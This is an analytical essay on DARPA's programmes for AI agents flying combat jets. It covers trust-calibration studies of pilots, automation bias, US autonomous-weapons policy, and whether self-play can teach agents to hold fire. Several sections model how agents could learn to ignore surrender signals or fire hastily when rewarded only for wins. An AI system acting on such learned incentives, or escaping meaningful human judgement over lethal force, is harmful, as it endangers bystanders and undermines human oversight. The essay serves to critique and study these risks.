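DARPA will use the VENOM jets for AIR, its programme for combat beyond visual range. Under AIR, DARPA plans to study teams of agents that see only part of the situation and face conditions that drift from those in training. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust such agents in the confusion of war. Aircraft that fight from many miles apart will seldom come within 500 feet of each other, so the limits that matter for them are those on which aircraft an agent may shoot at.

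### Whom the limits protect

The Defense Department called the training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire "ethical requirements". But the rules on distance and gun angle exist mainly to keep two friendly crews from colliding during practice. Other limits protect other people, and they differ in the information an agent would need to follow them.

| Limit | What the agent must know | Whom it protects |
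|---|---|---|
| Stay 500 feet apart | Distance to the other aircraft | Both crews |
| No gun shots beyond 135 degrees | Distance and angle | Both crews |
| Stay above the floor | Altitude | Its own crew |
| Stay below a set g | Acceleration | Its own crew and airframe |
| Keep a clear avenue of fire | Positions, and who is friendly | Friendly aircraft |
| Hold fire on an airliner | What the aircraft is | Bystanders |

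An agent can measure the first four at every instant from position and motion, so training can penalise every breach and an override can act before one happens. The view is strongest for these four, and the flights support it, at least when safety pilots and other safeguards are in place.

The rule requiring a clear avenue of fire comes closer to judgement about restraint, because it stops an agent from taking a shot that might hit a friendly aircraft. ACE began testing it in simulation in 2021, when two agents fought as a team against one enemy and could use missiles as well as guns. In The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, Javorsek says that the fights let his team assess how agents handled restrictions meant "to prevent fratricide". The article includes no results on how well they did. Applying the rule is still mostly a matter of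 geometry, as long as the agent has reliable information about which aircraft are friendly.

People could write more limits like this. A rule could bar an agent from firing near a civilian airport or at an aircraft that is broadcasting an airline's identification code. An override would be simpler for weapons than for collisions, because it would only have to block the shot, whereas Guardrails has to find a manoeuvre that keeps the jet safe.

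The difficulty is calculating the margin. For the 500-foot rule, the software subtracts 500 feet from the measured distance, but no such subtraction works for the airliner with a failed radio that is heading for a city. An airliner and a bomber can fly the same path at the same speed, and a limit based on position and speed would treat them alike. A designer could add a program that identifies aircraft and forbid the agent to fire whenever it reports an airliner. The limit would then be only as good as the identification, and somebody would still have to build the program that makes the hard part of the judgement.

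The flights provide no evidence about that part. The agents' opponents were either simulated or known aircraft taking part in the tests, such as the F-16 in the 2023 dogfights and the T-38 in the 2026 intercepts. Aviation Week also points out that the distance and angle limits would not apply in a real war. The Air Force would presumably relax them when the agent carried real weapons in combat.

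## The view that judgement stays with the pilot: how ACE measured trust

DARPA leaves the airliner problem to a person. In its plan for ACE, a human may set the strategy, select and rank the targets and choose the weapon, while the agent handles the manoeuvres and tactics of each fight. On this view, nobody has to teach the agent restraint, because it never decides whom to fight.

Tim Grayson, the DARPA office director who called dogfighting "a closed-world problem", made a similar distinction. He told Aviation Week that battle management and intuitive decisions were "still a long way off" for machines. He imagined pilots switching between aircraft types without long retraining, because the AI would work the controls while they supplied the judgement. AI has improved a great deal since he said this in 2020, but the case for leaving the decision to a human also rests on the need for somebody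 to answer for a wrongful shot.

Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, said in Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021) that the programme's real goal was to create teams of humans and machines. He had told Aviation Week that he would call the trials a success if they convinced "even a couple of pilots" that the agent was making smart decisions.

The Air Force had already tried a modest version of this arrangement. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) describes Death Claw, a system that took over the last part of aiming a gun and kept the sight on the target. Test pilots flew it in November 2017 on the jet that later became the X-62A. Their performance improved substantially, and all of them commented favourably on the system.

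A pilot using Death Claw was still flying and watching the target, whereas under ACE the pilot is meant to look away from a dogfight and run a larger battle while the agent fights. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, told the journalist Sue Halpern that without trust, "the human will always be watching the A.I." A pilot who keeps watching the agent has no attention left for the larger battle.

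### Too much trust and too little

Glenn Taylor is a scientist at SoarTech, which entered an agent in the trials and later led the first phase of ACE's research on trust. Taylor's *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022) defines the terms that ACE's researchers used. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how well the agent performs, or seems to perform, in a given situation.

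Misuse means relying on the agent too much, for example by leaving it in control when the pilot should take over, and disuse means relying on it too little. Trust is calibrated when both are as rare as possible.

Taylor borrows a test for miscalibrated trust that Okamura and Yamada published in 2020. It uses three probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the agent succeeds at the task, P_man is the chance that the pilot succeeds by hand, and P_trust is the pilot's estimate of P_auto.

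- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot would win 70% of fights by hand. If the agent wins 60% but the pilot thinks it wins 80%, the pilot will hand over the controls and do worse, which is over-trust. If the agent wins 90% but the pilot thinks it wins 50%, the pilot will keep the controls and also do worse, which is under-trust. The test checks the pilot's decision, so it ignores mistaken beliefs that don't change that decision. For example, a pilot who thinks the agent wins 99% of fights when it wins 90% is still right to let it fly.

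### Pilots who took over

Much of ACE's trust research took place at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Its founder, Tom Schnell, had spent years recording heart rate, sweat and eye movements in people operating cars, helicopters and other aircraft. Halpern watched a simulator test there in May 2021 for a New Yorker article, which Low (2022) reposted in *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*.

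An Air National Guard pilot sat in the simulator wearing a virtual-reality headset. An agent flew his aircraft through a series of dogfights while he played a simple video game in which his eight blue aircraft had to shoot down eight red ones. Without his knowledge, the researchers had set up some of the dogfights to go well for him and others to put him in danger. An eye tracker recorded when he looked up to check on the agent and for how long. He could also stop a fight, which the researchers called "paddling off". They counted both checking on the agent and stopping a fight as signs of distrust.

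In the first fight, the pilot paddled off, taking control back from the agent, when the enemy came up behind him and prepared to shoot. Later he did the same when he was in no immediate danger, even when his aircraft had a chance of a good attacking position. He said afterwards that he was looking for the agent's limits: "What is too conservative, and what is going to get me killed."

The graduate student who had helped to design the experiment told the pilot that he had "completely violated the construct", and that to make him a battle manager they would have to push his behaviour the other way. But the pilot's approach seems sensible. He had never flown with this agent, so he had no basis for deciding how much to trust it, and stopping it early was an easy way to find out. DARPA wanted both to increase trust and to calibrate it, but those aims conflict when a pilot already trusts a poor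 agent.

Katharine Woodruff, who interviewed the pilots, said most of them trusted the agent when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't. That is roughly what calibrated trust should look like. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft and was deeply suspicious of the technology.

Bad early experiences with a system can make pilots distrust it for a long time. The F-16's ground-avoidance system sometimes pulled up for no reason during testing, and test pilots stayed wary of it for years. The system had saved at least eleven lives by the time of Halpern's article.

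### The studies in the air

*Automating Flight Control* reports that the Iowa laboratory also tested pilots' trust during flights in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with cockpit sensors that record the pilot's physical responses. Trust measured in a simulator may not carry over to a real jet, because a simulator can't hurt anyone.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues asked whether they could measure trust during a live dogfight. Nine pilots from the Air Force Test Pilot School's pool of experts took part in nine short scenarios in flight. In each, the pilot did a mission manager's task while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, mental workload and task performance.

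They concluded that three things might indicate changes in trust: whether the pilot disengages the agent, how much the pilot visually checks on it, and the pilot's mental workload. They validated these measures against traditional questionnaires. They left it to future work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust, so the study could not show whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

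Nine pilots is also a small sample. If the researchers compared one average score per pilot, a correlation between gaze and questionnaire answers would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Repeating scenarios adds data but doesn't make the group more varied. Test pilots look for faults in new aircraft for a living, so an ordinary squadron pilot might check an agent less often.

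*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a test of a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between watching the agent and doing other work. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live air combat manoeuvres, with and without the system, while the researchers measured their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload.

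Smith and Schnell only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft, however, so a human pilot presumably flew the manoeuvres. This is a reasonable and safe way to study a cockpit before the agents are ready. But it means that the experiment tested a way of managing attention, not whether any particular agent deserved the extra trust.

The rise in trust is also hard to interpret because it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. Better performance on the other tasks doesn't show that they had, because a pilot who forgot about the agent would also have more time for those tasks. A stricter test would have the agent occasionally make dangerous mistakes and count how many the pilot caught with and without the system.

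### What a glance can reveal

ACE inferred a pilot's trust in the agent from the pilot's gaze. A pilot who trusts the agent will get on with other work rather than keep looking up in case it blunders. Javorsek's slides describe the method as dividing the pilot's attention and then using an eye tracker in the helmet to measure where it goes.

But a pilot may look away from the fight for reasons other than trust, such as a game that leaves no time to look up or a distracting radio call. A pilot who glances up often may distrust the agent, or may just be curious about a new machine. A pilot with a high workload may be anxiously monitoring an agent they distrust, or may be too busy to do anything except rely on it.

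The fight itself can also affect how often pilots look up. Thompson's (2022) master's thesis at Iowa, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, studied how factors such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on display affect a pilot's workload. If a close pass always makes pilots look up, more glances during close passes are weak evidence of how much they trust the agent.

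Researchers can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could make the agent less reliable while keeping the game equally hard, then make the game harder while keeping the agent the same. Trust is the better explanation if the number of glances changes with the agent's reliability, but if it changes with the game's difficulty, the pilots are probably just busy. Questionnaires also help, though people's stated trust in automation is a poor guide by itself to how they will use it.

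Taking over from the agent is just as ambiguous. Javorsek recommends counting flight hours per disengagement, much as self-driving car companies report miles per disengagement. Those companies treat disengagements mainly as evidence about the car, while the Iowa researchers treated them as evidence about the pilot. The safety pilots in the X-62A's 2023 dogfights never disengaged the agents, which could mean that the agents flew well, that the pilots trusted them too much, or both.

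The car comparison also shows roughly how much evidence the Air Force lacked. Javorsek cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver. In 2022 the Air Force had one or two suitable test aircraft, and he argued that it would have to convert full squadrons and fly thousands of hours. The Air Force has made a start on this with the VENOM jets.

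### Showing the pilot how reliable the agent is

Pilots can better judge how much to trust the agent if they have some information about when it is likely to fail. SoarTech's contract under ACE was to measure a pilot's trust, compare it with what the agent could do, and adjust the trust to match. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the company's first phase of work included testing a display for this purpose.

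Taylor describes a version that SoarTech built in virtual reality. It added three cues to the pilot's head-mounted display:

- a pointer that showed whether the agent judged its position to be offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way this was changing
- an estimate of the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, so that "W30: 75" meant 75%
- a warning of the direction and force of the next hard turn, with a voice alert if the g-load would pass a threshold

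The win estimate is the closest of these to a measure of trustworthiness. SoarTech planned to have a separate program calculate it from the agent's past performance in similar situations, so that the pilot wouldn't have to rely on the agent's own estimate. Anyone could check the number over many fights, because the agent should win about 75% of the times when the display reads 75.

Pilots found the position pointer useful, although some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor thought it had to be reliable to be of any use. The turn warning was not fully working in time for the evaluation. The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than anyone could read, so the display had to smooth out the changes.

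Phil Chu, a science adviser to ACE, told Halpern that four seconds' notice of the agent's next move would be "a very long time". It would be for a pilot worried about a collision, because two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover about 7,000 feet in that time, more than twice the range of the simulated gun in the trials.

Taylor also warns that a display can reduce trust in an agent that is performing well, and that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes show the pilot that the agent deserves less of it. A designer's willingness to include such warnings is a good test of whether they want to calibrate trust or only increase it.

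### Letting the agent fly and letting it choose

All of these studies measure whether pilots will let a machine fly. In the Iowa simulator, the experimenters had already decided who the enemy was, so when the pilot looked down at his game, he was trusting the agent only to deal with that enemy.

A study that PsyPost describes came a little closer to a decision about force. Fighter pilots in a simulator supervised four drones at a time through six scenarios, four of which included a drone that made errors. The pilots had to report odd behaviour and select one drone to strike a ground target. This tested whether they could spot an unreliable drone. The scenario supplied the target, so they did not have to decide whether to attack it.

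People's trust in one ability may nevertheless carry over to the other. Fortune reported that after his flight in May 2024, Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He had seen it manoeuvre skilfully against a jet that everyone involved knew was friendly. This was evidence of tactical skill, but had almost no bearing on whether the AI could recognise an aircraft it should leave alone. His remark also conflicts with ACE's division of labour, under which he would not have needed to trust the AI with the decision to launch weapons.

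Lauren Reinerman-Jones, a SoarTech scientist, made a similar leap from trust to ethics when she told Halldale that "AI that is trusted is the future for legal, moral, and ethical autonomy." But a pilot can trust an agent that shoots at the wrong aircraft. Trust would have moral weight only if it were calibrated to how well the agent tells enemies from everyone else, and ACE's published trust studies did not measure that.

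DARPA's division of labour also leaves unclear whether the pilot or the agent decides when to fire. The human may select the target and the weapon, and the agent handles "engagement tactics". In a gun fight the moment to fire may last a fraction of a second, so an agent that had to wait for the pilot's consent would lose much of its advantage. If the agent fires by itself, the pilot has to exercise judgement earlier, when assigning the target.

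### A supervisor who defers to the machine

Critics of this arrangement doubt that the pilot would really be judging, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. If software suggests the targets and the pilot approves nearly all of them, the pilot's decision is only a formality.

Suppose an agent mistakes an airliner for a bomber in 20 out of 1,000 intercepts, and a pilot who checks independently would catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. Two airliners would still be in danger. If the pilot instead accepts half of the agent's identifications without checking, ten mistakes go unexamined and the pilot misses one of the other ten, leaving eleven airliners in danger.

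The test for over-trust that Taylor borrows would not necessarily detect this. Suppose the agent is right 98% of the time and the pilot alone is right 90% of the time. By this test, a pilot who always defers is well calibrated because the agent is right more often, yet all 20 mistakes go through. The formula compares the agent alone with the pilot alone, so it leaves out the benefit of two separate checks. For decisions about killing people, that benefit may justify sometimes holding fire on a real enemy.

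Experimental evidence supports the worry about busy pilots. In research on how military aviators use automation, a higher mental workload made them more likely to comply with it (p < .001, meaning chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than once in a thousand times). Compliance isn't always a mistake, since the automation may be right. But ACE's pilot is supposed to run a battle while the agent fights, so the programme creates the conditions in which people tend to go along with a machine.

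Speed makes the problem worse. Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida who studies trust in technology, compared fast combat software in an interview with Halpern to an air bag, which would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval. Slides from AFIT, the Air Force's graduate school of engineering and management, raise the question of whether a human can be "actively engaged in the decision" at all if the agent observes and acts faster. They list inadequate time and poorly calibrated trust among the threats to human control. Critics gave a similar warning about targeting software in general at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

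Defenders of ACE's arrangement can reply that the fast decisions and the moral ones usually come at different times. Engineers decide in advance what kind of crash should set off an air bag, and nobody thinks the driver has lost control of anything important. Similarly, a pilot could identify an enemy and choose to attack before the dogfight starts, with time to think, and then leave the split-second flying to the agent. There is also some evidence that when people can choose when to hand over a task, their reliance better matches the system's ability and they spend less time watching it needlessly.

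DARPA's answer works better for lone, unidentified aircraft than for a crowded fight. The pilot can see the markings of the airliner with the failed radio only after getting close, when the agent is already flying and the pilot may be looking at something else. But an airliner isn't trying to escape or shoot back, so the agent could fly up beside it and hold fire until the pilot had looked. Waiting for consent is a serious disadvantage in a gun duel but matters very little in an intercept like this. In a crowded fight, friends and enemies mix, and the pilot has neither the time nor the attention to check each shot.

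A pilot fighting beyond visual range may have no independent view of the target to check the software against. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If a pilot approves a target because a screen labels it hostile, much of the judgement has already taken place in that software.

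### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to a March 2026 briefing by the Congressional Research Service. The department's summary of the 2023 version says that the weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the weapons must have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

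The phrase "appropriate levels" could cover both a pilot who consents to every attack and a commander who assigns an agent a target and then does not intervene, since it does not require a person to approve each shot. The department's public statements sometimes sound stricter. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", without saying which decisions are critical.

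On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

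Congress may also write the requirement into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would oblige the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive's wording is similar, but it asks for systems that allow people to exercise judgement, while the draft asks the department to make sure that they do. An override that the pilot is too busy to use might satisfy the directive. To show that it had met the bill's requirement, the department would need evidence of how often pilots reject a bad target that a machine proposes.

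## The view that restraint gives self-play nothing to score

DARPA's plan for ACE leaves the decision not to shoot with the pilot. Sceptics think an agent could not learn restraint as it learned dogfighting, over millions of practice fights. They argue that a decision to hold fire has none of the three things self-play needs: a score that a computer can calculate, a simulator that produces whatever the score depends on, and an opponent whose improvement teaches the agent something useful. A dogfight has all three, largely because one side's gain is the other's loss.

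Sparrow (2015), a philosopher at Monash University, makes a closely related argument in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*. He says that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, which is much harder for a machine than recognising a tank, though he sees no reason in principle why a machine could never do it. He was writing about autonomous weapons in general, five years before the trials, so applying his argument to self-play extends it.

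### What the law requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains several duties to hold fire. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes people who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 42 forbids attacks on people, other than airborne troops, who are parachuting from an aircraft in distress. If they land in enemy territory, they must get a chance to surrender before being attacked, unless they are plainly still fighting.

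The rule of proportionality, in article 51, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a pilot has an enemy bomber in range above a town. If the pilot shoots, the wreck may fall on houses, and if the pilot waits, the bomber may reach a naval base. The protocol gives no formula for weighing the houses against the naval base, so somebody has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

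Under article 49, this rule applies to air combat only where it may harm civilians on the ground, as in the example of the bomber. Article 57 adds a duty to take "all reasonable precautions" against loss of life among civilians in the air, such as airline passengers. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it. Sparrow notes that the duty to spare an enemy who has surrendered is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

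A computer could check some of these duties far more easily than others. A simulator can record a parachute opening, and designers could penalise shots at a parachutist much as they penalised flying below the hard deck. The sceptics' argument is therefore weak for article 42. It is stronger for surrender, which depends on intent, and strongest for proportionality, where what must be measured is itself a judgement.

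*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The article concludes that the attacker would have to use the drone. A computer could make that comparison, since it only has to count expected deaths. But the prior question of whether to attack at all depends on how many civilian deaths the headquarters is worth, and the article simply assumes a limit of twenty.

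### No credit for a shot withheld

At the end of each fight, the simulator in the trials gave what DeMay and colleagues call a "true score", which depended on events such as damage to an aircraft or a descent through the hard deck. Withholding a shot is not such an event, and whether the pilot was right to hold fire depends on who was in the other aircraft and what they would have done next, neither of which was in the simulator.

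A case from the Second World War shows what such a score would leave out. On 20 December 1943 Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot, caught up with an American B-17 bomber over Germany. Other fighters had killed its tail gunner and crippled its engines, and it had fallen behind its formation. By the two pilots' later accounts, Stigler could easily have shot it down. Instead he flew alongside, escorted it towards safety, saluted and turned away. He later compared the crew to men in parachutes.

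In the trials' simulator, a damaged aircraft flying straight would have been about the easiest target, and a second or two of steady aim from 1,000 feet would have won the fight. If Stigler had flown alongside until the 300 seconds ran out, he would have got a draw, the same result as a pilot who could not aim. An agent that happened to spare the bomber early in training would therefore learn not to.

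Designers could add points for sparing a crippled bomber, but first they would have to decide whether Stigler was right. The bomber was trying to escape, so even the modern article 41 would probably not have protected it. If its crew got home, they might bomb another city. Many people admire his decision, but his commanders would probably have punished him for it, and he kept it secret for years. Running more simulated fights could not settle whether he was right.

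### The price of a mistake

Most decisions to hold fire involve uncertainty about the other aircraft. Suppose hitting a hostile aircraft is worth *B*, hitting a harmless one costs *C*, and holding fire is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the aircraft is hostile, the average value of shooting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If hitting a harmless aircraft is as bad as hitting a hostile one is good, the agent should fire whenever the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the chance has to be above 0.9. An agent facing an aircraft with a 0.8 chance of being hostile should therefore fire under the first set of values and hold fire under the second.

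Once somebody has chosen these values, self-play could teach an agent a good deal. Let *B* be 1 and *C* be 9. At an 80% chance of hostility, shooting returns an average of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. Suppose the agent can instead fly closer and find out for certain what the aircraft is, losing 0.1 from its score for fuel and risk. If it then shoots only at a hostile aircraft, its average return is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Training on this score should lead the agent to look first, even if nobody programs it to. Looking first is part of restraint, and the sceptics would be wrong to say that practice could not produce it.

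But an agent could not learn from practice that *C* should be 9 instead of 1, because it would get steadily better by its own score when trained with either value.

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show the stakes. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the US frigate Stark, whose crew had not fired on the jet, and killed 37 sailors. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

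Suppose a captain expects that stopping a real attacker would save 37 lives and that hitting an airliner would kill 290 people. A captain who counts every life equally would fire only if the probability of an attack were above 290/327, or about 0.89. For a captain who gives ten times as much weight to the ship's own crew, the threshold falls to 290/660, or about 0.44. If an aircraft is 60% likely to be attacking, the first captain would wait and the second would fire. They disagree about how much a sailor's life counts against a foreign passenger's, which an agent cannot learn from radar data or from winning fights.

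The protocol does not set the number either. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, which suggests a high threshold, but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough.

### Who is in the simulated sky

The agent also needs an estimate of *p*, and in training this depends on which aircraft the designers put in the simulator. In the trials the only other aircraft was always an enemy, so *p* was always 1.

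Suppose a simulator's designers make half of the unidentified aircraft hostile and half harmless. One pattern, such as a fast approach with no answer on the radio, is 20 times as common among the hostile aircraft as among the harmless ones. In the simulator, an aircraft that fits this pattern is hostile 20 times out of 21, or about 95% of the time. Even an agent with a threshold of 0.9 will learn to shoot at it.

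If the same agent flies in real airspace where only one unidentified aircraft in a hundred is hostile, the chance that an aircraft with the same pattern is hostile is 20/(20 + 99), or about 17%. If the agent keeps the habit it learned in training, about five out of every six aircraft it shoots at will be harmless. This happens because its designers misjudged what share of aircraft would be hostile, and it can happen even if the agent flies perfectly and its values have not changed.

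Flight 655 is a case of mistaken belief too. According to the US Navy, the crew of the Vincennes took the Airbus for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter, though Iran has always disputed this. The plane had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft, and the ship was in the middle of a fight with Iranian gunboats. If the Navy's account is right, the crew believed they were firing at a fighter, so they did not decide that the deaths of the 290 people aboard were acceptable. A heavy penalty for hitting airliners would not have stopped an agent that made the same mistake.

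The shot would have counted as a complete success if scored on damage. The Airbus was large, climbing steadily and taking no evasive action.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more optimistic about identification in the air. It says that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry equipment that identifies them as friend or foe, which makes the distinction easy for many weapons. That is often true, but bombers and transports can cruise at an airliner's speed, and Flight 655 was transmitting a civilian code when the Vincennes fired. The case also gives the optimistic view some support. The ship's own system recorded the Airbus climbing while frightened crew members reported that it was descending towards them, so software that read the data correctly might have held fire.

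A simulation of the identities of aircraft is much harder to check than a simulation of their flight. The developers of the X-62A's agents could fly a turn, compare it with the simulated one and correct the difference. Nobody can run the equivalent test for an airliner that strays towards a warship during a battle. Real cases are rare, and each one is different. An agent could also come to rely on a quirk of the simulator, as Javorsek warned that Falco might have done. If all the simulated airliners flew at round-numbered altitudes, for instance, the agent might learn to identify airliners by that alone.

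### Why a surrender signal would stop working

In dogfighting, a better opponent forces the agent to fly better. If the agents could also surrender, a better opponent would probably teach the agent to ignore surrenders. This is a prediction from a simplified game, not an experimental result.

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and an escape 0. The attacker is in a good firing position when the defender rocks its wings to signal surrender. If the defender means it, it stops fighting and takes the loss. If it is faking, it escapes when the attacker holds fire, but an attacker that keeps firing will still hit it nine times out of ten. The table shows the attacker's average score. The defender's score is the negative of the attacker's.

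| Attacker's response | Genuine surrender | Faked surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 1 | 0 |
| Keep firing | 1 | 0.9 |

If attackers begin by holding fire, a defender scores −1 for surrendering honestly and 0 for faking, so defenders learn to fake. Against fakers, an attacker scores 0 for holding fire and 0.9 for shooting, so attackers learn to shoot. By then, surrendering honestly is no better for the defender than being hit, and the surrender signal no longer has any effect.

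Surrender survives among people because, unlike in this kind of game, both sides can gain from it. A prisoner is much better off than a dead pilot, and Sparrow points out that surrender also saves lives on the winning side, which would otherwise have to go on fighting. People also remember and punish fake surrenders. Article 37 classes a feigned surrender as perfidy and forbids using it to kill, injure or capture an enemy. In self-play, each fight usually starts afresh, so an agent that cheated in one carries no bad reputation into the next.

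Designers could try to preserve the signal by penalizing attackers that fire on a genuine surrender. If half of all surrenders were genuine, the penalty would have to exceed 0.9 to make holding fire worthwhile. If only one in ten were genuine, it would have to exceed 8.1, and it would have to keep rising as defenders learned to fake more often. A penalty for faking would work better, but it would have to exceed 1, because a smaller one would not deter a defender that was about to lose 1 anyway.

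Designers could also make surrender final, so that the signal ends the fight as a resignation ends a game of chess, and no agent can fake it. An agent trained under this rule might respect surrenders perfectly in the simulator, but it would never have practised telling a real surrender from a trick.

Sparrow expects much the same from human opponents. If a machine could not recognise perfidy, he writes, its targets would signal surrender whenever they were vulnerable and resume fighting once it had moved away. He adds a problem that applies especially to uncrewed aircraft, which cannot take prisoners. People who had surrendered to such a machine might be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time if no crewed unit came to collect them. Both sides would know this, and might come to distrust every surrender to a machine.

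*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law requires a combatant to express surrender clearly, so nobody has to infer intent, and that machines can already recognise raised hands and abandoned weapons. This is a good answer to doubts about machine vision, which has improved greatly since Sparrow wrote. It does less to answer the problem of incentives, since an agent could recognise every signal of surrender and still learn from self-play to ignore it.

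A better reply is the article's observation that recognised forms of surrender usually involve giving up the means to fight. A pilot who ejects has lost the aircraft and cannot use the pause to escape in it. The table then has no column for faked surrender, and the attacker scores 1 whether or not it fires on the parachute. Training would give it no reason to hold fire, but even a tiny penalty for firing would be enough. Restraint towards opponents who have disarmed themselves could therefore survive self-play. The problem remains for signals such as rocking the wings, which leave the aircraft as dangerous as before.

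It is also unclear how often a pilot could surrender without ejecting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* says that aircraft can signal surrender by waggling their wings, and the International Committee of the Red Cross recognises that aircraft and their crews can surrender. But Sparrow says that air-to-air combat has no widely agreed way to do it, so he counts it among the domains where a machine's inability to recognise surrender would matter least. If he is right, designers would have no standard signal to put in the simulator. They could let the agents develop one, but it might be a signal that no human pilot would recognise.

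Sparrow considers giving every military unit a "surrender beacon" that transmits an agreed signal, and thinks aircraft could plausibly carry one. A beacon would make the signal unambiguous, though a pilot could still switch it on dishonestly. Anyone whose beacon had failed would also be unable to surrender to a machine that recognised no other signal.

How well a machine must recognize surrender may depend on how long it operates alone. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo that can run for about forty minutes before it hits. If the target surrenders in that time, the result is a tragedy, but the person who fired has committed no crime. An agent that a pilot sends against a particular fighter already in view is on a fairly tight leash, though its opponent may have several chances to surrender during the fight. An agent that patrols for hours and chooses its own targets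 is on a long leash, and nobody else can notice a surrender.

### Tactical scores are human choices too

The main objection to the sceptics is that people also chose the scores for dogfighting. The organisers of the trials invented the damage formula and the hard deck, and Lockheed Martin's engineers rewarded PHANG-MAN for positions that pilots liked. If designers can set a reward for getting behind an opponent, they can also set a penalty for hitting an airliner, and an agent can learn to avoid that penalty through self-play.

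The sceptics can reply that a dogfight exposes bad tactical choices. PHANG-MAN's designers gave almost no credit for hits from very close range, and their agent lost the final 16–4. Heron's league discarded agents whose rewards had led them to fly badly. Dogfights don't test a penalty for hitting airliners in this way, because an agent whose penalty is far too low will kill more bystanders without losing more fights.

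An agent without restraint may even win more fights. Suppose two agents meet an unidentified aircraft, and each becomes surer of what it is over several seconds. One fires when it is 60% sure and the other waits until it is 90% sure. Whenever the aircraft turns out to be hostile, the hasty agent gets the first shot. A league that ranked agents only by their wins against enemies would therefore keep the hasty agent and drop the careful one, unless it also penalized firing on aircraft that weren't hostile.

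The objection still has some force, because scoring tactics involves value judgments that no fight can test. The weight Heron gave to survival, for example, helped make Falco willing to attack head on. The company could not have learned from more practice whether this was too reckless, since the answer depends on what a jet and its crew are worth. But much of dogfighting, unlike restraint, does not depend on such judgments. Almost everyone agrees that an agent that flies into the ground has made a mistake.

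The sceptics are therefore right that self-play cannot determine the penalty for a wrongful shot, but an agent could still learn restraint if people set that penalty and supplied a realistic mixture of friends, enemies and bystanders. They could set the penalty by choosing a number or by giving judgements from which a program could infer one. Practice could then teach the agent when to wait and when to take a closer look.

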